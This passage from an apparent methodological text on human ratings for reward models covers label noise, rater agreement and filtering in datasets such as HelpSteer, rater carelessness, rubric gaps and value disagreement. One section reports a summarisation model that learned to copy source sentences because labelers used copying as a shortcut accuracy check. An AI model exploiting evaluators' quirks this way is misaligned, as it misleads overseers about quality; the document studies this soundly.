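If the better text would win 70% of comparisons (p = 0.70) but 30% of labels are reversed (e = 0.30), it wins only 58%. A reward model with enough data can still learn the right order, but detecting a 58% preference takes about seven times as many labels as detecting a 70% preference. If e exceeds 0.5, the worse text wins more often and the model learns the wrong order.

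Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, deliberately flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Reward models of various sizes kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Keeping 79% can still mean accuracy close to chance. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing, which is right half the time, would keep 71% of it. As the share of flipped labels rose, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but mostly stayed on the correct side.

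More recent tests had similar results. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed about a third of 300,000 labels. The reward models still improved with more data along the same general curve as before, though the researchers think noisy data needs more comparisons before the curve appears clearly. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, accuracy on a standard test fell from 0.843 to 0.804. It fell to 0.757 with half the labels replaced and to 0.532, about chance, with all of them replaced.

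Real raters disagree most about texts that are nearly equal, so their mistakes are not spread evenly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped 30% of labels, choosing either the most clear-cut pairs or the closest ones. Flipping the clear-cut pairs left the reward models largely intact, while flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed what they had learned. The second test is harsher than ordinary disagreement because it reversed every close pair, whereas raters who couldn't tell two texts apart would guess and reverse only half.

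Mistakes that many raters share are more dangerous than guesses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn errors that consistently favour certain wording, and that collecting more data doesn't reliably remove them.

### Testing with the same labelers

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to test a model with the labelers who had trained it. A high score shows that the model has learned what those labelers choose, which may not be what the researchers wanted. Training also rewards the model for exploiting the labelers' quirks.

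After training on 60,000 labels, a summarisation model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Copied sentences made up 71% of its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of its summaries of news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy. Some labelers seem to have relied on that check, and the model learned to write summaries that passed it.

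The agreement table shows a possible sign of this problem. If labelers understand a task as the researchers do but make more random mistakes, a researcher and a labeler should agree more often than two labelers. That was true for happiness, where a researcher and a labeler agreed 44% of the time and two labelers agreed 38% of the time. For summaries, the figures were 38% and 46%, so the labelers may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. With only 100 sets per task, this reversal could be chance. The hotel could make the same check by having its own managers label a small batch.

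### OpenAI's later practice

OpenAI changed how it worked with labelers for its next study of summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then wrote instructions and paid new labelers to train on a shared set. On some training items, labelers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only labelers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement. They also answered questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

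In the main task, a labeler read two summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that reading the post first would have hidden. The labeler then used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. Most comparisons had one labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's work came from a shared pool so that the researchers could monitor agreement.

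Two labelers chose the same summary 72% of the time. On a subset of the data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures exclude comparisons where someone had no preference, and chance agreement is 50%, so they aren't directly comparable with the four-way results. Chance-corrected agreement between labelers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 in the 2019 study to 0.44, while agreement between researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. Better training seems to have brought labelers up to the researchers' level. Much of the remaining disagreement came from the task itself, and researchers reached about 95% agreement only when they discussed the comparisons.

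Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler chose the same summary as a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers matched a researcher's 77% of the time. This is close to what would happen if each person independently picked the better summary 83% of the time. Any two people would then agree 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers would match a researcher's 78% of the time. The team still usually bought one label per comparison, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

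For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI used about 40 contractors on a much wider range of tasks. To select them, it had candidates flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write answers to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Those hired then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but they are not independent because one person ranked the whole set. Most comparisons again had only one labeler because of cost.

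These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group that produced no training data, which partly addresses the risk of having the same people produce the training data and test the model. That group came from the same suppliers but took no screening test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't guarantee higher agreement, though the two groups may have judged outputs of different difficulty. Labelers also prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

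### Scores for separate attributes

The chip company NVIDIA collected separate scores for each attribute of a response. For its first dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters took a training course and a test with 35 sample responses, then scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each response had one rater.

For *HelpSteer2*, the next version, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score every response from 0 to 4 on the same attributes. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. About 1,000 raters took part, and each rated two responses to the same prompt in succession to keep the scores consistent.

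The table shows agreement at three stages, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

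The improvements included clearer guidelines for difficult cases, which can make raters agree more. But Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar ratings of each response and removed raters who often disagreed with others. The rise in agreement from 0.465 to 0.706 therefore reflects both better rating and the selection of ratings and raters, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

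In the last step, the researchers only filtered the data, dropping the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness rose by 0.085. Agreement on correctness rose almost as much because the two scores were highly correlated (0.94). Agreement on complexity and verbosity hardly changed, since the filter didn't use those scores. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and its supplier excluded about half of all annotations.

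A hotel should expect rater agreement on cheerfulness to be closer to that for verbosity than for correctness, because raters can't look up the answer. The low kappa for coherence probably comes partly from how similar the responses were, since their average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4.

### How discarding raises agreement

NVIDIA also had raters compare the two responses to each prompt, and this dataset shows filtering most clearly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Raters could not choose zero, but they could reject both responses.

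Agreement on the raw scores, measured by kappa, was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar scores for each task and dropped the task if those three spanned more than two points. For example, a task scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three closest scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This removed 10% of the tasks and raised kappa to 0.843. The researchers also dropped tasks whose average score rounded to zero, such as one scored −1, −1 and 1. These were 22% of the samples, and removing them raised kappa to 0.878.

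Filtering of this kind can produce high agreement even when raters guess. If three raters chose at random among the six scores, only 28% of tasks would pass the two-point rule, but kappa for those tasks would be about 0.83, because the rule admits only scores that are close together. With five random raters, every task would pass, because at least three of their scores must be on the same side of zero, and scores on the same side never differ by more than two points.

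The raw kappa of 0.489 was well above zero, so NVIDIA's raters weren't guessing. The kappa of 0.843 after filtering couldn't have established this, because it measures how similar the retained scores are. The raw figure indicates how far a new rater would probably agree with an existing one, so a developer who hires three raters and keeps all their scores should expect something closer to 0.489.

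In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later restored the discarded HelpSteer2 samples and derived preferences from the differences between helpfulness scores. They reported a kappa of 0.389, about half the published 0.791 for helpfulness. Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a difference between two scores contains the noise of both.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same filter on a much larger scale. It collected comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, again with three to five raters per task and scores from −3 to 3. The raters did not score separate attributes. They needed a relevant degree for science tasks and work experience for programming tasks. After filtering, 40,476 samples remained, with a kappa of 0.890.

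The company that supplied the raters may also have influenced that figure. One company's raters mostly chose scores near −2 and 2. The raters for the multilingual tasks came from another company and more often chose scores near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. Kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual tasks and at least 0.894 for the others. Wider spacing between scores can raise kappa even if raters are no better at judging, because the same small disagreement then counts for less.

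### Whether discarding helps the model

Higher agreement in the data doesn't guarantee a better model. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still helped, and excluding raters who often disagreed with the rest didn't improve the model.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found, by contrast, that the 20% of comparisons with the lowest estimated preference strength made the reward model significantly worse, and that reversing those labels improved it. The two results are compatible because a doubtful label still helps if it is right more than half the time, as the low-confidence labels in OpenAI's study probably were. The improvement from reversing the labels in the 2024 paper suggests that they were wrong more often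 than right. A developer therefore needs to know whether disputed labels are uncertain or mostly wrong before discarding them.

A reward model trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test, against 73.9% for the same base model trained on an older public dataset. Filtering may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the way people rated them.

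Discarding disputed items also removes the evidence that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted about as strong a preference for one response when raters had been divided as when they had agreed. Keeping every rater's label didn't fix this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines the individual labels in datasets such as HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 into proportions, so if two of three raters find a reply more cheerful, the training label is two thirds instead of a clear win. It then trains reward models on these labels to predict uncertainty as well as an average score.

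Developers still discard weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a dataset about how AI assistants should use what they remember of a user, participants compared two answers on a five-point scale. The researchers kept 821 of 972 judgments after removing incomplete or suspect work. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

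The researchers therefore tested models only on the "much better" judgments. The gap between those two percentages is in the expected direction, but with so few repeats it could easily be chance. Leaving out the close calls also makes the test easier. A hotel that tested its reward model this way would learn whether the model can distinguish a delighted reply from a gloomy one, but not a friendly reply from a slightly friendlier one.

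## Why raters disagree

The labelers OpenAI screened and trained still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Whether a developer should try to remove such disagreement depends on its cause. Suppose one of the hotel's raters gives a reply a 2 for cheerfulness and another a 5. One of them may have skimmed the reply. The rubric may not say whether a warm greeting makes up for a flat answer. Clumsy grammar may have lowered one score, although the form asked only about cheerfulness. Or both raters may have read carefully and followed the rubric, but disagreed about whether the reply sounds warm or pushy.

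Researchers can't distinguish these cases with an agreement coefficient, so they have changed the raters, the instructions or the outputs and compared the scores.

### Carelessness and lack of skill

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared English teachers with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Both groups rated 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, whose stories often strayed from the prompt. Three people scored each story from 1 to 5 on four questions. The table shows the average scores.

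| Raters | Author of the stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one story at a time | People | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Crowdworkers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers, two stories side by side | People | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowdworkers, two stories side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
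| Teachers | People | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

In a study by Karpinska and colleagues, teachers rated human stories 1.28 points higher on relevance than AI-generated ones, while crowdworkers who saw one story at a time rated them only 0.27 points higher. When the researchers repeated the crowd ratings of the human stories on another day, the gap shrank to 0.02.

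Skill explains only part of the difference. Crowdworkers who saw a human story next to a GPT-2 story found a gap of 0.79, so those who saw only one kind had partly lacked a point of reference. The teachers also had far more practice. They rated 400 stories each and said they needed 10 to 20 to settle on a standard, whereas most crowdworkers rated one or two. Finally, the same three teachers scored both kinds of story, so their leniency affected both scores equally, whereas different crowdworkers scored each kind.

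Some workers were also careless. Amazon's records overstate working time because people open several tasks at once, so the researchers measured the gaps between submissions instead. One worker whose recorded average was six minutes per story had typically spent 13 seconds. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. The teachers took about 70 seconds for a human story and 87 for a GPT-2 story. Requiring a high approval rate didn't keep careless workers out, since customers rarely reject work. *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of machine storytelling, cites a worker who said that many people use browser plugins to hoard tasks, so well-paid tasks easily attract careless workers.

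More skilled raters did not always have a higher alpha. On the grammar of human stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.19 and the crowdworkers' was 0.21, even though all three teachers gave the same score to 35.5% of the stories and all three crowdworkers did so for only 15.5%. The teachers' scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha. Their scores varied more on the relevance of GPT-2 stories, where their alpha was 0.54 and the crowdworkers' was 0.10.

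Lack of skill is easier to measure when each output has a known answer. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained crowdworkers whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages (stories, local news or recipes). Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. Alpha for the GPT-3 passages was between 0.00 and 0.05, yet about half of the answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

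The researchers read 150 of the workers' explanations. Nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only a quarter concerned content. Some workers took a spelling mistake as a sign that a person had written the text, while others took it as a sign of a machine.

Brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 passages slightly, to 52% with detailed instructions, 53% with paired examples and 55% with single practice examples. Only the last gain was statistically significant. Workers who had read the instructions and were judging stories had the highest agreement of any condition, an alpha of 0.11, and their accuracy was 50%.

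These results are out of date as evidence about the models, but the raters' habits still give the hotel a reason to test applicants on replies whose scores it has already decided, rather than rely on approval rates or agreement.

### Unclear rubrics

Karpinska and colleagues asked their raters one short question per attribute and labelled only the ends of the scale, as "lowest" and "highest". To find out why the three teachers disagreed, they had two of them rescore 60 of the most disputed cases without seeing their old scores, then discuss the cases together. In about 20% of cases, one of the two disagreed with their own earlier score and attributed it to a lapse.

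Other disputes arose because the question was ambiguous. One story used slang that broke the rules of formal grammar but suited its prompt, and "How grammatically correct is the text?" doesn't specify whether that counts as an error, so one teacher scored it high and the other low. Some disputes arose because a teacher lacked general knowledge that the story relied on. After discussion, the teachers agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements reflected how strict each teacher was.

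That 80% probably overstates what a better rubric would achieve. The researchers had picked the most extreme disagreements, some of which would have shrunk on a second scoring anyway, and when two people meet, one may simply give in to the other. A fairer test would add the ruling on slang to the rubric and have new raters use it.

Some gaps in a rubric are harder to notice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgments.) Each rater could be perfectly consistent, so asking them to rate an output twice wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer has to ask them what they think the word means.

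### Other features that leak into the score

Even attentive raters with a clear question can let one quality of an output affect their judgment of another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this in two experiments with crowdworkers. In the first, raters checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. The researchers also mixed in answers that a model had written to a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request.

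Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers. Inattention can't explain this, because they scored the misplaced answer below the one beside it more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then found errors to match it.

The second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

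| Tone requested | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None specified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate, while the researchers rated them the least accurate. The researchers knew what they were looking for and checked only about 60 answers of each type, too few to establish that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance. The crowdworkers were free to look facts up and had been asked to.

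Measuring agreement between raters doesn't reveal a shared bias like this. In the first experiment, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by a coefficient called AC1, a level Hosking and colleagues considered good.

Answering one question can also affect how a rater answers another. Raters who had checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. The hotel could therefore have different people rate cheerfulness and fluency. It could also add spelling mistakes to copies of a few replies and have separate raters score the originals and the copies. If the misspelled copies score lower on cheerfulness, fluency is affecting the cheerfulness scores.

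### Differences in values and perception

Three raters per output are too few to show whether opinion is divided. If 40% of people consider a chatbot's answer unsafe, three raters will all call it safe about one time in five. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, each rated by far more people. One part of the data has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 American raters, of whom 104 remained after the researchers removed 19 for poor work.

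Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. Overall, they considered the chatbot's reply safe in just over 60% of ratings and unsafe in 33%, and were unsure in 6%. A safety specialist also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert one in 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Random mistakes wouldn't be so lopsided. The counts are consistent with experts spotting violations that ordinary people missed, but also with ordinary people finding the policy too strict.

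Agreement within racial and ethnic groups also varied, but the ranking depended on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed most according to a reliability coefficient, while White raters did when the measure was how many people chose the most popular answer. The second measure doesn't correct for chance, so a group that nearly always answers "safe" scores well on it. Each group had only 13 to 25 people.

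Some of the apparent diversity may be error. Aroyo and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if a rater said yes to any of the 16 questions. A rater who wrongly said yes to 2.5% of questions at random would call a third of safe replies unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design.

### Judgments that are not stable

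A rater may also have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. For each person and each topic, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the topic / average variance of random sets of the same person's scores

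Each random set contains as many scores as the topic does, with a minimum of five. Suppose a rater scores five requests about self-harm 70, 80, 80, 80 and 90. The variance of those scores is 50, and random sets of five of this rater's scores have an average variance of 500. The ratio is 0.1, so the rater treats the topic fairly uniformly. A ratio near 1 means the scores are as scattered within the topic as across unrelated requests. Because the baseline comes from the same person, using the whole scale doesn't in itself make a rater look inconsistent.

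Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their scores were steadier than the random baseline. The averages were spread continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters whom a developer could remove. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between topics accounted for about half of the unexplained variance, and differences between people for only about a ninth. Race, sex, age, education and politics barely predicted the ratios. This newer evidence is about how steady the judgments of each group's members are, not whether one group finds more requests harmful than another.

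The ratio is a rough measure, because requests on one topic can deserve different scores. A question about how a school records grades is less worrying than one asking for pupils' personal details, and a careful rater who scores them 10 and 80 will look inconsistent. Comparing a rater's scores for two requests with the same meaning is a more direct test. Across three such pairs, a person's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters may have seen differences that the researcher didn't. For example, two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems got average scores of 79.6 and 64.7.

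In another dataset, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figures don't measure how common inconsistency is. Other parts of the conversation may also have affected the scores.

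Inconsistency matters more if it pushes scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, the steadier half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less steady raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their detailed results, they count 17 reversals when only the steadier raters vote and 11 when only the others do, but they don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts.

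They read the 13-point gap as a sign that unstable judgments bias the data towards leniency. But the scale may create part of the gap. Strict raters, who give nearly every dangerous request a score close to 100, have little room to vary within a dangerous topic, so they will tend to look consistent. Removing the "inconsistent" half of the raters could then remove people with a more permissive view.

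### Disputes about the target itself

In all these studies, the researchers chose the questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked people what a good answer should do. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four answers, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The cleaned data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

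Some of the criteria contradict one another. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, two positively rated criteria were to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it and to include relevant Islamic context. When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without breaking the law, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection and also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. An answer can hardly do both. Clearer wording wouldn't resolve these conflicts, because the criteria are already clear.

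The data can't show how widespread such conflicts are. Hitzig and colleagues chose topics on which people's values differ. Also, only the person who wrote an added criterion rated it, so a positive rating may be just that person's view.

They released the criteria in two sets. The full set includes criteria that conflict. The core set, which they made with the help of language models and human reviewers, has up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. For the hiring question, the core set drops both the moral objection and the neutral tone, and keeps a warning about legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype.

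In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Scores based on either the full or the core set of criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time. The full set ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core set 76%. So dropping the conflicting criteria didn't make the scores worse at predicting what the crowd preferred overall. However, that test couldn't detect a loss to people in the minority, because the combined ranking had already averaged out their views. Hitzig and colleagues note that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

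### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Some researchers treat disagreement as a fault to fix by training raters, adding examples to the rubric and adjudicating, which means having raters or a supervisor settle disputed scores. On this view, a reply can't deserve both a 2 and a 5 if the target is settled. Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert raters or practice tasks, and Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions and a trained pool of raters would reduce leakage. Adjudication also improves the rubric, since each ruling can become an example for later raters.

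Making agreement the goal is dangerous because raters in a meeting may settle on a shared mistake or defer to the most confident person. Agreement can also rise simply because the developer discards the scores that don't match, as in NVIDIA's preference data.

Aroyo and colleagues, by contrast, do not assume that differences between raters are a bias to remove. They want developers to keep every score and information about who gave it. An average can't show whether raters were divided or all lukewarm, and a developer would want to treat the two cases differently. Full data can also serve unplanned purposes. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reuses the 990 DICES conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question and each rater's country, age group, gender and education.

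With this approach, random slips look like minority opinions. Suppose 10% of raters call a cheerful reply gloomy. Asking the same raters again would help show why. If their answers were random slips, someone who said "gloomy" the first time would have only a 10% chance of saying it again, whereas raters who really find the reply gloomy would mostly repeat their answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues would run such checks first. They would then discount answers that reflect no real preference, fix the rubric when raters read it differently, and keep the full spread of scores only for opinions that pass these checks. For a basic check, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, until each rater has 15 to 20 repeats. Each rater must therefore score at least about 190 items, which rules out crowdworkers who do one or two tasks and leave. They acknowledge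 that it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting scores this way produces a better reward model.

When the developer has fixed the target in advance, as with Solaiman and Dennison's written positions, raters need a tighter rubric and adjudication, even if the subject is controversial. People who object to the target should have their say before rating starts, and data like CoVal's is useful at that stage. When there is no agreed target, as with what counts as a safe or respectful answer for a varied public, the spread of scores is a finding, and using a rubric to remove it means choosing one side's view.

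The hotel could need both methods. If it asks whether a reply's wording expresses gladness, it has already defined the answer, and its raters should argue over hard cases until the rubric covers them. To learn whether guests feel welcome, it should ask many people who resemble its guests. It should keep all their scores, because a reply that delights most guests may still be the wrong one to send if a quarter of them find it insincere.

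## What published papers report, and what happens when ratings are repeated

Suppose the hotel reads that a new method makes a model's writing more cheerful, according to human raters. To judge that claim, it needs to know what question the raters answered, how many raters there were, how many texts they scored and how often they agreed. Papers often omit some of these details, so other researchers can't tell how much to trust the result and may be unable to repeat the study to check it.

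### Surveys of practice

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers on text generation published between 2000 and 2019. According to *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023), Howcroft and colleagues found that researchers named and described their criteria very differently, so they matched the names to a common list of underlying properties. A second survey, by Amidei and colleagues (2019), covered 135 papers from a ten-year period and found that researchers often departed from good practice with Likert scales, for instance in how they tested ordinal scores for significance.

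Papers use different names for similar attributes, which makes their results hard to combine. In *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems*, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) reviewed 23 papers, from two 2020 conferences, on programs that write poems, jokes, stories and similar texts. To measure novelty, researchers asked about originality, surprise or unpredictability, and some asked about the opposite, typicality. A 4 for surprise in one paper may not mean the same as a 4 for originality in another.

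Fifteen of the 23 papers gave no reason for their choice of questions. Two of the others borrowed questions about poetry from an older paper, which hadn't justified them either. The number of raters ranged from 2 to 154, and the number of rated items from 2 to 250. Most papers didn't make clear how many outputs each person had judged. This matters because three people who rate everything provide much weaker evidence than many people who each rate a little, as Steen and Markert showed.

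Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also found that almost all the researchers reported only which system their raters scored highest. The exception was a study led by Hämäläinen on poems that a program had adapted into Finnish dialects. On a five-point scale, raters scored the standard Finnish versions higher on every question. When they chose between two versions side by side, on different questions, they more often picked the dialect poem as original, creative and poem-like. Because the questions differed as well as the format, format alone may not explain the reversal, but a paper with only one of these tests would have missed it.

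Loakman and colleagues reviewed papers from 2018 to 2023 on generating humour, irony and sarcasm, and found that few described their raters' backgrounds and many relied on crowdworkers. A rater's background can determine how they score these attributes. One of their examples is an ironic remark about food being "80% halal", which makes sense only to someone who knows that food is either halal or not. A hotel that wanted jokes in its replies to guests from many countries would face the same difficulty.

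Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 that discuss problems with evaluation, and sorted the problems into 22 types. One type is human evaluation, where the complaints include inconsistent criteria, raters with different expertise, sensitivity to the scale, heavy workloads and unstable rankings. Only 24 of the papers, about 9%, dealt with how researchers report their evaluations, while 102 dealt with the measures themselves. Dhar and colleagues also found that institutional checklists for researchers omit many of the 22 concerns, and that papers now discuss some concerns less often than they used to. Researchers may have solved those problems or lost interest in them.

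### Ratings in research on controlled generation

The papers closest to the hotel's problem are about controlled text generation, the field that develops methods for making a model write with chosen attributes. Most of their evidence comes from automatic classifiers, usually followed by a small human evaluation.

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) steered GPT-2 towards a positive or negative tone, towards a topic, or away from toxic language. Raters scored how well each text matched the target attribute, how fluent it was and how well it followed from the prompt. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten methods could combine attributes in new ways. For example, a model might learn from positive reviews by men and negative reviews by women, then have to write a negative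 review by a man. *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steered stories by Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 towards mixtures of emotions, styles, tones and topics. The table compares these evaluations with the 2026 study of style vectors by Diallo and colleagues.

| Study | Outputs rated | Raters | Scale | Rubric | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (2023) | 100 per task | 3 | 1 to 5 | Describes every score | None reported |
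| Zhong and colleagues (2024) | 10 per method, dataset and setting | 3 | 1 to 5 | Describes every score | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Li and colleagues | Not given with the method | 5 | 1 to 5 | Describes only 1 and 5 | Not given with the method |
| Diallo and colleagues | 19 per emotion and strength | 10 per text | 0 to 7 | None | Intraclass correlation of 0.05 to 0.43 for one rater |

#### Rubrics with gaps

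A rubric can describe every score without distinguishing them all. In the 2023 rubric for relevance to the target attribute, scores of 3 and 4 have the same description, "very related to the desired attribute". If every text from a method fitted that description, the method's average could fall anywhere between 3 and 4, depending on the raters' habits. The four strongest methods for controlling tone averaged between 3.51 and 4.03, so most of the differences among them lie in this undefined range. In the rubric for following the prompt, the top score describes grammar and fluency instead. These may be copying errors in the appendix, and readers can't tell whether they also appeared on the raters' forms.

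The 2024 rubric separates 3 from 4 by counting attributes. A text gets a 3 if at most one attribute is wrong, a 2 if at most two are wrong, and a 1 if none is right. This works for texts with three target attributes, but two of the four datasets have only two attributes, so a text that misses both qualifies for both a 2 and a 1. One dataset has four attributes, and a text that gets only one right fits none of the descriptions.

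Despite these gaps, the three raters' agreement was unusually high, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.78 for every method and setting. Counting attributes is easier than judging an impression, which could explain the high agreement on relevance, but the raters agreed about as well on fluency, which involved no counting. They also had to guess the reviewer's gender, one of the target attributes, from a restaurant review. A classifier that Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained to do this was right only 71% of the time.

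#### What ten texts can show

The variance formula used earlier gives the precision of an average from ten texts and three raters. If the variance is 0.40 between texts, 0.10 from leniency and 0.50 from noise, then

0.40/10 + 0.10/3 + 0.50/30 = 0.09

and the standard error is 0.30. When the same three people rate two methods, their leniency cancels out, and the standard error of the difference is 0.34. The methods' averages must then differ by about 0.66 points to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true difference must be about 0.94 points, nearly a quarter of the whole scale.

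High agreement between raters would help little. Even if they always gave identical scores, the averages would still have to differ by 0.55, because ten texts are a small sample of what a method can write.

The 2024 paper averages its scores over datasets. An average over all four covers 40 texts, which lowers the threshold to about 0.33. One method's relevance score fell from 4.10 on familiar combinations of attributes to 2.55 on new ones. That drop is clear even with so few texts, and it supports the paper's main finding that new combinations are harder. The three best methods on new combinations scored 4.01, 3.84 and 3.75, but the study is too small to rank them.

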